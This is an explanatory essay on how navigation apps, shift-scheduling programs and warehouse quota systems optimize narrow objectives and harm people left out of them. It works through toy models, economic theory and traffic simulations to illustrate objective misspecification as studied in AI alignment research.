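# Harms from Routing, Scheduling and Warehouse Quota Software as Evidence about Misspecified Objectives

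## How these systems choose, and what a misspecified objective is

Routing apps such as Google Maps and Waze give drivers directions, and school districts and delivery companies use related programs to plan bus and van routes. Shops, restaurants and hospitals use scheduling software to decide who works when. Warehouse operators use quota software to compare the number of items each worker handles in an hour with a target. These systems affect a great many people. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, put the distance driven with that app alone at over a billion kilometres a day.

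Most of these programs maximize or minimize a quantity called the objective function, such as a driver's travel time. Engineers add constraints that every acceptable answer must meet, such as not sending a car the wrong way down a one-way street. The software then searches for the best-scoring answer that meets the constraints. Anything left out of both the objective function and the constraints has no influence on the result, however much it matters to somebody.

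Residents have blamed routing software for traffic on quiet streets, shift workers have blamed scheduling software for unstable hours and pay, and warehouse employees have blamed quota software for injuries. AI safety researchers are interested in these complaints because they worry about the same fault in far more capable systems, which might pursue a badly chosen goal with much greater effect. The everyday cases are useful because they have already happened, so researchers can ask the people affected about them.

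### How a navigation app picks a route

The app treats the road network as a graph of short road segments joined at junctions, and gives each segment a weight based mostly on travel time. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes segments 50 to 100 metres long on average, which the system groups into stretches of about twenty. For each stretch, a neural network predicts the travel time now and at several points over the next hour. Its inputs are recent speeds, in two-minute windows, and the usual speeds for that time of day and week, averaged over 17 weeks. The system uses the predicted time for the first stretch to estimate when the car will reach the second, and then uses the second stretch's forecast for that moment. Live speeds come from the phones of people already on the road. According to Google, predictions for short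 trips depend mostly on these live speeds, while predictions for the far end of a long trip depend more on historical patterns.

Once every road segment has a weight, finding the route with the lowest total weight is an old problem with fast solutions. The classic method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outward from the start and always extends the partial route with the lowest total so far, until it reaches the destination, without having to list every possible route. When traffic changes during the trip, the server can repeat the search with new weights and reroute the driver.

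Travel time alone is a poor objective even for the driver. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared routes that the software would suggest with routes that people actually drove. The fastest predicted route matched the driven one exactly in 39% of cases worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things drivers dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads, raised the figure to 43%. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, raised it to 50% by estimating from 110 million training trips how attractive each road is to travellers. Those drivers had the app's directions on screen, so the percentages partly reflect advice they were already getting. This work refines Google's account of what travellers prefer, but a record of trips doesn't show whether a family would like fewer cars outside its house.

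According to Waze's *How search results work*, the app ranks routes by road restrictions, user preferences, road type, estimated arrival time, and length and number of segments, in that order. Wazeopedia, the wiki of the volunteers who edit Waze's maps, gives more detail. Closed roads and forbidden turns are constraints, so Waze won't route drivers through them however much time that would save. Other features, such as toll roads or leaving a private road for a public one, add a penalty in minutes. Waze counts these minutes when it compares routes but leaves them out of the arrival time it shows the driver. The company keeps the sizes of the penalties secret.

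Routing software can send drivers through side streets without being programmed to use them or to avoid traffic lights. Waze's *Routing server*, a community guide based, by its own account, partly on observation and speculation, explains how. A long wait at a light lowers the average speed recorded on the road before it. If the speed falls far enough, the software ranks a longer route through side streets higher.

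The objective omits a trip's effects on other people, including the noise, the risk to a child crossing the road, and the delay each extra car causes to the cars behind it. Arora and Kreidieh, two Google engineers, write in *The power of collaboration* (2026) that the leading products route each vehicle individually and that system-wide optimization "is not yet present". Fuel use is a partial exception. It affects everyone through the climate, and Google recommends the most fuel-efficient route when it takes roughly as long as the fastest.

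The companies chose these objectives, and drivers can adjust them a little in the settings. Local governments set speed limits and closures, so a town can change some of the constraints, for example by banning a turn, but it can't change the weights. Drivers get most of the benefit, while other road users and the people along the route bear effects they had no part in choosing.

### How shift software builds a schedule

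Scheduling programs usually begin with a forecast of demand. ADP's *Retail workforce optimization FactSheet*, a brochure from a large payroll company, advertises forecasts based on sales and customer traffic, in intervals as short as fifteen minutes. Manik and Raber (2024), in *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services*, describe three common ways to turn a forecast into a staffing target. A productivity standard raises staff in proportion to demand, for example by assigning one cashier to a set number of customers. A service standard requires enough staff to serve a fixed share of demand. An economic standard assigns a cost to each worker and a value to each customer served, then sets the number of staff that maximizes total value minus total cost. Manik and Raber add that planners usually set the target without using any knowledge of the available workforce, which they consider only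 afterwards.

They enter it as variables. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) contains the textbook version. Let xₑⱼ equal 1 if employee e works shift j and 0 if not, let cₑ be the cost of one shift by that employee, and let dⱼ be the number of people that shift j needs. The program must then

minimize Σₑ Σⱼ cₑ xₑⱼ

subject to Σₑ xₑⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every shift, and to a minimum and a maximum number of shifts for every employee.

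Software that scores schedules only by their wage bill gives the same score to any two schedules with the same wage bill, even if one gives a cook the same four mornings every week and the other scatters the hours and changes them again on Thursday.

Real scheduling models are more complex, and parts of them are meant to protect workers. Gusmeroli and Bettinelli (2024), in *A Mixed-integer Linear Program to create the shifts in a supermarket*, describe a model built for a store of a large Italian retailer with 66 employees. The retailer wanted to minimize uncovered work rather than wages, so that staff would not be overworked, and the model penalized neglecting important tasks more heavily. The law supplied constraints on daily hours, consecutive days and rest between shifts. On three real weeks, the program cut uncovered work from more than 350 hours a week to between 59 and 110 and broke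 no constraints, whereas the managers' own schedules had broken between 544 and 744 a week. Gusmeroli and Bettinelli work for the firm that built the model, and they measured success by the model's own objective, but the result is a reason to doubt that rosters were kind to workers before computers made them. The published constraints also cap a worker's hours in several ways without guaranteeing anyone a minimum.

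ADP lets customers "lock down" labour budgets so that a schedule cannot exceed them, which makes cost a hard limit rather than something to reduce. Workday, another vendor, says that its optimizer balances worker preferences with business needs and legal compliance, but its brochure does not give the weights. Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products and found that 32 advertised help with labour laws. They also warn that managers who can see sales forecasts can raise and cut staffing to match, which makes workers' schedules unstable. Setting and changing shifts at short notice in this way is called just-in-time scheduling.

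In shift scheduling, the employer sets the objective within what the vendor's product allows, and a store manager often edits the resulting schedule. Cutting an hour on a slow afternoon saves the employer an hour's wage. The worker loses that wage, and the cut disrupts whatever they had arranged around the shift. Several American cities and one state have tried to change the employer's incentives by requiring predictability pay, which is extra pay owed to workers when a shift is changed or cancelled at short notice. In principle, such a rule needs no new software, because a program that minimizes labour cost can include the extra pay as a cost of changing the schedule.

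### How a warehouse sets and enforces a rate

A quota system uses less mathematics. Workers scan each item as they pick, pack or shelve it, and the scanner records who handled what, and when. A worker's rate is the number of items handled per hour. The employer compares it with an expected rate, which may come from timed trials of the task or from the recorded pace of other people doing the same job. The software can rank workers, flag long gaps between scans as idle time, and generate a warning when someone falls below the expected rate. Repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. Practice differs between companies and even between buildings, and Amazon and its critics disagree about whether the company's expectations count as quotas.

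Quota software need not search for a best plan. It measures each worker's rate, and the workers do the optimizing because their jobs may depend on that number. The rate is an unusual objective because it takes effect through people, who can skip a stretch, lift with a twisted back or leave a spill on the floor if doing so saves seconds. Where the expected rate is based on colleagues' pace, it can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. As the slowest workers speed up to avoid a warning, the overall pace increases, and so does the expected rate.

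The objective includes items per hour. Breaks, shift lengths, error limits and safety rules are constraints to the extent that supervisors enforce them. Strain on the body is left out unless the employer deliberately allows for it when setting the rate. The employer chooses the measure and gains the output, while the worker bears the injury. Some of the injury's cost returns to the employer through compensation claims, sick leave and training replacements.

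### Proxies, externalities and affected parties

Each of these objectives is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) explains that designers accept proxies because the real goal is often harder to measure or optimize. For example, minutes are easy to count, but no sensor can measure whether a journey was good. A proxy may work well for years, so using one does not prove that a system causes harm.

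An externality is a harm to people who are not party to the decision that causes it. The standard example is a resident of a street that has become a shortcut. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader definition, which counts serious repercussions for a system's users as well as for non-users and the environment. The difference matters most in the workplace. An economist could object that warehouse workers accepted the job and its pace in return for a wage, so a sore shoulder is part of what they agreed to. But few of them had any say in the rate, and many could not have known beforehand what it would do to them. The term "affected party" makes it unnecessary to settle this dispute first, because it covers anyone who bears a system's effects, whether or not they use or own it.

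### Three types of misspecification

An objective is misspecified when what the system optimizes differs from the outcome that some party wants. The definition is incomplete until one says which party. Pan and colleagues sort these differences into three types, illustrate each with a traffic example, and then test nine flawed objectives in simulations.

An objective is misweighted when it includes the right things in the wrong proportions. Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, which rise when cars accelerate hard. Its traffic system has a misweighted objective if it counts both travel time and acceleration but gives acceleration too little weight. Shift-scheduling software is probably another example when its objective includes both labour cost and worker preferences. If any small saving overrides those preferences, workers are little better off than if the software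 ignored them.

A city that wants short commutes might also judge congestion by the average speed of vehicles. Higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes, but not always. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological misspecification; a plainer name is a wrong measure, a different quantity used to capture the same idea. The warehouse rate is a wrong measure from the employer's own point of view. The employer wants useful work, and items per hour is a close substitute, but a worker who shifts heavy boxes or stops to clear a jam can score below one who handles lipsticks.

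Scope misspecification occurs when the objective counts effects only on some places, times or people. In the traffic illustration, monitoring every road costs too much, so the city monitors only its highways. The highway figures improve, but congestion moves onto local streets. The example is hypothetical, but residents describe something similar with navigation apps, whose objective covers the driver's trip but not its effects on people who live along the route.

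Systems don't always fit neatly into one type. A rate that leaves out injuries is too narrow in scope as well as a wrong measure, and a roster program with no term for stable hours omits them entirely, which is worse than weighting them badly. The distinction is still useful because the repairs differ. Changing the weights can fix misweighting, but a harm outside the objective's scope has to be measured, or at least noticed, before anyone can weigh it.

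Is an objective misspecified if it serves its owner well and others badly? If a navigation company wants satisfied drivers and has them, nothing is wrong with its objective by the company's own standards. The traffic on the side street is then an externality, to be dealt with by road closures, taxes or law, as people have dealt with factory smoke. Kulynych and colleagues separate the two mathematically, using one function for the value that the provider extracts and another for the benefit to people and their surroundings. Even a provider that sincerely tries to maximize both will cause harm if its understanding of that benefit is wrong. A common mistake is to include only the users.

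Someone who thinks everyone affected should count will call the same objective misspecified. But affected people disagree. Keeping cars off a side street often sends them past homes on the main road, and an objective that included everyone would still have to set how much each person counts. Owners can also misjudge their own interests. An employer who loses trained staff to injury may have misspecified the rate by its own standard. Which description fits a case depends partly on who gained or lost and who knew about it.

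## What mathematical models predict

Every quantity in a mathematical model is known, so we can work out the consequences of a narrow objective and compare them with those of other objectives. In a real city it is hard to work out who gained and who lost from a routing app, because nobody knows what drivers would have done without it. A model's conclusions hold only where its assumptions do, and we can't learn from the model how often real roads, shops and warehouses meet those assumptions.

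### A highway and a side street

In an invented example, 4,000 drivers travel every morning from the same suburb to the same city centre. The highway takes 30 minutes however many cars use it. A side street takes 10 minutes when empty and one more minute for every 100 cars that use it, or 10 + n/100 minutes for n cars.

If each driver or app picks the faster road, cars keep moving to the side street while that route takes less than 30 minutes. They stop when 10 + n/100 = 30, which gives n = 2,000. Each of the 4,000 drivers then takes 30 minutes, for a total of 120,000 minutes.

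A planner who wanted the lowest total driving time would instead minimize

n(10 + n/100) + 30(4,000 − n) = 120,000 − 20n + n²/100.

Total travel time is lowest at n = 1,000. The street then takes 20 minutes, and the total is 1,000 × 20 + 3,000 × 30 = 110,000 minutes.

Now suppose the noise, fumes and danger from each car on the street are as bad for the residents as ten minutes of driving is for a driver. Adding 10n to the total gives 120,000 − 10n + n²/100, which is lowest at n = 500.

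| Cars on the side street | Minutes to drive it | Total driver minutes | Cost to residents, in minutes | Everything together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (street closed) | – | 120,000 | 0 | 120,000 |
| 500 | 15 | 112,500 | 5,000 | 117,500 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 110,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 120,000 | 20,000 | 140,000 |

The difference between 2,000 cars and 1,000 comes from the delay that drivers cause each other. With n cars on the street, one more slows each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or n/100 minutes altogether. At 1,000 cars that is ten minutes, which cancels the ten minutes the newcomer saves by leaving the highway, but the newcomer notices only the saving. For this reason the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) treats congestion itself as an externality. The difference between 1,000 cars and 500 comes from counting the residents, whom even the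 planner had left out, so perfect cooperation among drivers would reduce traffic only to 1,000 cars.

With 2,000 cars on it, the side street doesn't save drivers any time. If the town closed it, every trip would still take 30 minutes, and residents would be spared harm equivalent to 20,000 minutes. Closing the street is still not the best policy in this example, but that depends on the assumption that each car does ten minutes of harm to residents. If each car does r minutes of harm, the best number of cars is 1,000 − 50r, so the town should close the street if r is twenty or more. No instrument measures r. The example also assumes that diverted cars use a highway that never slows down and has no neighbours, which is true of few real main roads.

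### Wardrop's principles and the price of anarchy

In 1952 the traffic researcher John Wardrop stated two principles for road networks. The first defines user equilibrium, in which all the routes in use between two places take the same time and no unused route is faster, so no driver can save time by switching alone. The second defines the system optimum, and Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) quote it in full in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*: "The average journey time is a minimum." They expect real city traffic to be closer to the user equilibrium, because drivers do not pay for the delay they cause.

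Drivers won't keep to the system optimum on their own. With 1,000 cars on the invented side street, each of the 3,000 drivers on the highway could save almost ten minutes by switching to it. A side-street toll that drivers value at ten minutes of their time would keep them on the highway. To reduce side-street traffic to 500 cars, the toll would have to be worth fifteen minutes, five for the delay to other drivers and ten for the harm to residents.

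Selfish routing can also make a new road slow everyone down, a result known as Braess's paradox. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives an example equivalent to this one. Two routes cross a town, each made up of a narrow bridge and a wide road. A bridge takes x hours when a share x of all the traffic uses it, and a wide road always takes an hour. One route starts with its bridge and the other ends with its bridge. Half the drivers take each route, so every trip takes an hour and a half. The city then builds a link from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second, so short that it takes no time to cross. A driver who uses both bridges and skips both wide roads now needs only an hour, so people switch. Once everyone has switched, each bridge takes an hour and every trip takes two. Going back to a wide road saves no time, because it also takes an hour.

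The usual measure of the harm from selfish routing is the price of anarchy, the total travel time at user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic, this ratio is at most 4/3 on any network. Braess's example reaches that limit, with a travel time of two hours at equilibrium and one and a half at the optimum. The invented city, with totals of 120,000 and 110,000, has a ratio of about 1.09. The bound counts in favour of routing apps because it limits the time drivers can lose by following their own interests.

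The ceiling depends on the linear delays. If delay can rise with traffic in any way at all, there is no limit to the ratio, although Roughgarden and Tardos show that selfish drivers never spend more time in total than twice as many drivers would under ideal routing. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, worked out the limits in between: about 1.63 when delay grows with the square of traffic and 1.90 when it grows with the cube. Traffic engineers commonly use a steeper curve still. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, gives it as

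t = t₀(1 + 0.15(f/c)⁴),

where t₀ is the time on an empty road, f the traffic and c the road's capacity. A road at capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one, and a road at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long. For curves of this degree Roughgarden's formula gives a limit of about 2.15. These are worst cases, which a real city may never approach. They also count only drivers' minutes, so a network with a perfect ratio of 1 could still have a thousand cars an hour passing a primary school.

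### When only some drivers have the app

In Wardrop's model, drivers know every road and how long it takes, but before smartphones most people followed the signs. Suppose that in the invented city only app users know about the side street. With no users, all 4,000 drivers take the highway and spend a total of 120,000 minutes. When a quarter of them have the app, 1,000 cars use the street, and the total falls to its minimum of 110,000. When half have it, the total is back at 120,000, and after that the street saves new users no time. The harm to residents rises until half the drivers have the app, and the combined total of driving time and harm to residents is lowest when only one driver in eight has it. People who praised the app in its early years and people who complained later could therefore both have been right, even though its objective stayed the same.

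In *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016) built a model of this kind with two classes of driver. Routed drivers take the quickest path. The others know less about minor roads and current conditions, so they mentally penalize low-capacity streets and prefer the highway. At equilibrium, no driver in either class can switch to a route they consider better. In slides on the same work, *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017) report that the apps make better use of the road network, but that routed drivers place a heavy burden on low-capacity streets.

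Cabannes proved a more general result for a similar model, in which drivers without the app choose from a restricted list of routes. He measures how much time the average driver could save by changing route while everyone else kept to theirs. This figure never rises as the share of app users grows, and it reaches zero when everybody has the app or, on some networks, much sooner. On a test network with one highway and two smaller roads, travel times became equal once 18% of drivers used the app. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) reports around 17% for a model of a freeway and its parallel roads in Pasadena, California. In the invented city it takes 50%, so the percentage depends more on the particular roads than on apps.

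Traffic that moves closer to user equilibrium does not necessarily get faster. Cabannes shows this with two versions of a Braess network carrying 100 vehicles. In the first, drivers without the app know only the path that uses both congestible roads, and trips take 4.25 units of time if nobody has the app and 3.75 if everyone does. In the second, drivers without the app do not know the connecting link, and trips take 3.5 units if nobody has the app and 3.75 if everyone does. The final traffic pattern is the same in both versions, so whether the app helped depends entirely on which routes drivers took before, which is the hardest thing to establish in field studies.

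Real traffic differs from these models in several ways. Cabannes holds the number of trips fixed, so nobody in his model switches to the train, leaves earlier or makes an extra trip because the highway has cleared. If new drivers fill the space, the town can end up with busy side streets and a highway as slow as before. The models also describe traffic after it has settled, leaving out the queues that form before then. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) follows traffic over time, with some drivers responding to live recommendations, and finds that congestion can build up at the entrance to the network and leave vehicles stuck there.

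An app might not produce the equilibrium at all. Samal, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Socially Optimal Multi-Modal Routing Platform*, sent Google Maps 1,000 requests for the same trip across Nashville within five minutes and got the same route every time. They calculated that the route would become heavily congested if everyone took it. Because the requests put no cars on the road, they didn't change the live speeds that Google could react to. The test is therefore evidence that the app did not spread drivers out in advance, but it doesn't show how quickly the app would have adjusted its routes once a queue appeared.

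Alexandre Bayen, the Berkeley engineer who supervised much of this work and later joined Google Research, as did Cabannes, has proposed that apps deliberately spread drivers over several routes. *Reducing Urban Traffic Congestion Due To Localized Routing Decisions* (Li, Saad and Lokhov, 2020) offers some support. In its model, unguided drivers react only to traffic on the next stretch of road, and most of the new links added to the network made traffic worse, much as in Braess's paradox. Giving some drivers central routing advice improved the model's score, which rewards early arrival, by up to 7% to 14% on average, depending on the network and the amount of traffic. Li and colleagues add that drivers with a wider view of the network might learn to avoid crowded shortcuts, so the model may overstate the harm from new roads where apps are common.

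Spreading drivers out is commercially difficult. An app that guided everybody in the invented city could reach the system optimum only by sending 3,000 of its users on a trip ten minutes longer than everyone else's. A rival could win those users over by showing them the side street. Madrigal (2018), in *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*, notes that the proposal would require competing companies to work together. Google told him it was constantly improving its algorithm to give users "the best directions", which does not address Bayen's criticism about other people's trips.

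### A cancelled shift

In a second invented example, a shop pays $16 an hour for a six-hour shift, or $96, and a manager can cancel the shift on the day. Scheduling software that compares takings with wages will cancel whenever it expects the shift to bring in less than $96 after the cost of the goods. If it forecasts $70 after that cost, cancelling saves the shop $26 and costs the worker $96 in pay.

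Now suppose the law makes the employer pay half of the $96 in lost wages. Cancelling costs the shop $48, and keeping a shift that brings in v dollars costs it 96 − v, so the shop does better to cancel only if v is below $48. The $70 shift goes ahead, and the shop loses $26 on it. A $30 shift is cancelled, because keeping it would lose $66, but the worker receives $48.

Whether half pay is the right amount depends on how much the worker values the free afternoon, which is worth less at short notice, when the babysitter is already on the way. If the afternoon is worth w dollars to the worker, the two sides together gain from cancelling only when v is below w. The shop will cancel in the same cases if it owes the worker 96 − w. Half pay is therefore exactly right for a worker who values the afternoon at $48, too little for someone who can do nothing with the time, and too much for someone who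 was hoping for a day off. A single legal percentage applies to all of them, so it corrects the weighting only on average.

The example assumes the shift is already scheduled, but employers can respond to the law before they schedule it. Suppose a shift is equally likely to bring in $130 or $20. Without the law, the shop schedules it, cancels in the bad case and makes $17 on average. With the law, the shop gains $34 half the time and pays $48 the other half, an average loss of $7, so it never offers the shift. Predictability pay could thus give workers steadier hours but fewer of them, and we can learn which effect is larger only from evaluations of actual laws. The model also assumes that the forecast is correct and that the manager has no reason to care whether staff resign.

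### Rewarding only what can be measured

A warehouse employer can count the items a worker moves but can hardly see how carefully the worker lifts them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, the employer has imperfect measures of some of them, and pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to the measured results. If the tasks compete for the same effort, a bigger bonus for one leads the worker to do less of the others. The employer should then reduce the bonus even for the task it can measure well.

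A flat wage beats any bonus for the measured task when three conditions hold: output is worthless without the unmeasured task, the worker cares about total effort and not about how it is divided, and the worker will put in some effort for a fixed wage. This result is an argument against adding a target just because a number is available.

Warehouses meet these assumptions only partly. Some tasks help each other. For example, a clear aisle makes picking faster, so a reward for speed may encourage tidiness. A rate enforced by warnings also differs from a bonus, because someone comfortably above the rate gains nothing by going faster and has room to be careful, unless the rate follows colleagues' pace and keeps rising. The largest difference is in who bears the loss when the worker neglects the second task. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer bears it and so has a reason to soften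 the incentive. When the second task is protecting one's own back, the worker has a strong motive to do it anyway, but the employer bears only part of the loss from an injury and so has less reason to ease the pace.

### Leaving something out of the objective

AI researchers have taken up this branch of economics because a reward function, like a contract, can't mention everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes this comparison and calls an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when leaving something out of a reward function must lead to bad outcomes.

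In one model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A machine is given an objective that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further to gain a little more of one in the objective.

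Pushing an omitted attribute to its lowest possible value need not be a disaster, since that value may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimization will eventually push a person's welfare to or below any given level, however low. First, the possible states at least as good as any given level must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In their example of a recommendation system with four relevant attributes and an objective that covers two, welfare rises at first and then falls, whichever two the designer picks. A harmful objective could therefore look successful in a short trial.

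The side street's residents lose some of their quiet, but traffic stops increasing at 2,000 cars because the next driver would gain nothing. The theorem assumes that the optimizer can always turn more of the neglected attribute into more of the proxy, but on this street extra congestion eventually harms drivers as well. A trip also can't take less time than it would on empty roads, which limits the possible gain. Strain on a warehouse worker is similarly limited, since an injured person picks slowly or not at all, but the limit is weaker if the employer can easily hire a replacement.

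The model also assumes that one person's wishes define success. If a navigation company does not care about the side street, the street is not one of its L attributes, and the theorem implies nothing about the company's loss. The theorem does apply to a city government that wants both speed and quiet but adopts speed as its only measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to prevent the machine from changing anything its objective does not mention, which for the side street would mean keeping through traffic at its old level. This requires knowing what to protect, which they concede is difficult when the list is long and partly unknown. The other is to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it covers what matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement near the current state if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people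 to react. If the machine may destroy a great deal of something for a tiny gain, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The second remedy also requires that the person remain able to revise the objective, which people on a cut-through street have never been able to do with an app.

### Misjudging the benefit to society

Kulynych and colleagues give a formula for the harm that a well-meaning provider does when it misjudges the benefit to others. The provider chooses its system's settings, θ, to raise both its own gain U(θ) and that benefit B(θ). It does not know B and works with an estimate, B̂. Among the settings where neither aim can improve without hurting the other, it picks the one with the highest estimated benefit, θ*. Had it known the truth, it would have picked θ°. Kulynych and colleagues define the externality as

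ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°),

the true benefit of what the provider chose minus the true benefit of what it would have chosen with correct information. A negative number means harm.

They derive that, for small errors, the harm grows roughly with the square of the error. On the invented street, a planner who thinks each car does residents five minutes of harm, when it actually does ten, lets in 750 cars instead of 500. The total is 118,125 minutes, which is 625 minutes worse than the best. A planner who forgets the residents makes twice the error, lets in 1,000 cars and loses 2,500 minutes, four times as many. The curve is almost flat near the best choice, so a small mistake does little harm. Even a poor estimate of what peace and quiet is worth to residents can therefore be far better than none.

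The derivation assumes that the benefit curves are smooth with a single peak, and that the provider nearly maximizes its own estimate of social benefit. A company that optimizes only its users' travel time is far from meeting the second assumption. In the invented city, such an app puts 2,000 cars on the street and loses 22,500 minutes compared with the best outcome, nine times the loss from the planner who forgot the residents. Kulynych and colleagues expect larger harms where providers have no incentive to care, which is partly why they look for countermeasures that affected people can use without the provider's help.

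In Kulynych and colleagues' formula, ΔB is zero by definition if the estimate is perfect, even when every available setting hurts people. Yet they also argue that a system with a harmful goal causes externalities under complete information, so the formula leaves out some of the harm they describe. They acknowledge that no function can capture everything people need or the unequal power between a provider and those it affects. Smoothness is also doubtful for some of these harms. Noise may rise gradually with each extra car, but a car either hits a child or doesn't, and a worker who misses one more shift may lose their flat.

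## What traffic simulations show about navigation apps

A traffic simulation moves individual vehicles through a digital copy of a real road network. Researchers can simulate the same morning twice, once with navigation apps and once without. They first have to decide how drivers without an app choose routes, and that assumption matters here as it did in Cabannes's Braess networks.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated the trips from GPS records of private cars and got routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. For each service, they raised the share of drivers following its advice from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and ran each step ten times with a new random selection of those drivers. For the other drivers, the program multiplied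 the travel time on each road by a random number between one and five before finding the fastest route, to imitate people who know their city imperfectly.

Google's own study, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021), started with real routes. It used phone location records and traffic counters to reconstruct a December day in Salt Lake City, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour. It then randomly picked as many vehicles as had asked Google Maps for directions and gave each the fastest route at the moment of departure.

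*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane, 2022) describes the largest of the three simulations, which covers 19 million trips in a day on a San Francisco Bay Area network of a million road links. Every driver starts on the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Drivers without live navigation stay on it, while the rest can switch during the trip if another route would save at least two minutes and at least a fifth of the remaining time.

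### Driving time and emissions

In Salt Lake City, drivers Google routed cut their travel time by 6.5% and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% on average. Many were already on the best route. Those whose route changed cut their travel time by 12.5% and their emissions by 3.4%.

These figures may be too low, as Google points out, because some drivers in the baseline were probably already following an app. Arora and colleagues also discarded trips longer than twenty minutes, or more than twice as long as the shortest path, so that a few extreme trips would not inflate the savings. But the savings are only for the routed drivers. The study doesn't report whether other drivers' trips became faster or slower, and it tested only one level of app use. Its simulated trip times were also off by about 25% at the evening peak. This error doesn't cancel the 6.5% saving, since both runs share the same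 flaws, but it does make a figure given to a tenth of a percent look too precise.

The simulated day fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter than usual. Google expected larger savings once traffic returned, but the Italian results give some reason to doubt this. In light traffic, emissions mostly fell steadily as more drivers followed the apps. In heavy traffic they fell at first, but later gains depended on the city and the service. In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70 to 80% of drivers used an app. In Milan, emissions with Google Maps and with the TomTom services kept falling up to full adoption, for a total cut of 19 to 22%. In Rome, emissions were lowest when only 20% of drivers used Bing Maps, or 40% used Google Maps. Beyond certain levels of use, they rose above the level with no app, by 9.1% for Bing and 2.2% for Google.

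The same service helped Milan and slightly hurt Rome. Cornacchia and colleagues observe that the apps moved Milan's traffic onto main roads with room to spare, and Rome's onto main roads that were already busy. They also simulated a ten-by-ten grid of identical streets. When all the cars had the same start and destination, the app users crowded onto fewer streets but emissions kept falling. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, emissions fell and then levelled off. Concentrating traffic can therefore be harmful when streams of cars have to share the same junctions, but it isn't harmful in itself.

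TomTom's eco-routing option, which balances travel time against fuel, followed the same general pattern as the others. Its benefit in Rome was greatest at 70% adoption and weakened after that, but it did not push the city's emissions above their starting level, as four other services did. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to eco-routing. In its model of six American cities, total emissions were lower when drivers weighed carbon as well as time. As the population grew, however, these drivers increasingly chose the shorter routes and created bottlenecks on them. Widening 0.46% of the road links cut emissions by 3% and travel time by 28%.

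The two studies may disagree partly because they handle congestion differently. Drivers in the American model settle into a user equilibrium. The Italian team collected its routes before running the simulation, so its simulated service kept sending cars into jams that a live service would have detected. This could exaggerate the damage at high adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues expect the reverse, that apps and drivers reacting to each other would concentrate traffic further, but they did not simulate it.

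In the Bay Area simulation, total delay kept falling as more drivers used apps that could reroute them, though more slowly once the share passed 70%. When 10% of trips could reroute, 130,000 did, and when all 19 million could, only 374,000 did, because most trips never met a serious delay. Those 374,000 trips took 35 minutes on average instead of 51, saving about 100,000 hours a day, but fuel use fell by just 0.4%. Even when every driver could reroute, drivers reacting to jams as they formed had almost twice the delay that Chan and colleagues calculated for the user equilibrium, in which drivers have already settled on the best routes.

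### Main roads or side streets?

Cornacchia and colleagues measured how widely traffic spreads by counting the road segments that at least one car used, which they call route diversity. It rose by about 1% at most when few drivers used navigation apps, then fell as more drivers used them. Traffic also moved towards highways and other high-capacity roads, which make up about 6% of the network.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Share of emissions on high-capacity roads with no app users | Same share at full adoption |
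|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% | 34% |

Waze told KALW (2017), a Bay Area radio station, that its app is "designed to spread cars out across the grid and alleviate traffic." Alexandre Bayen replied that apps can do this at first, but the effect changes as more drivers rely on them. The Italian curve is consistent with both statements, although the simulation did not include Waze.

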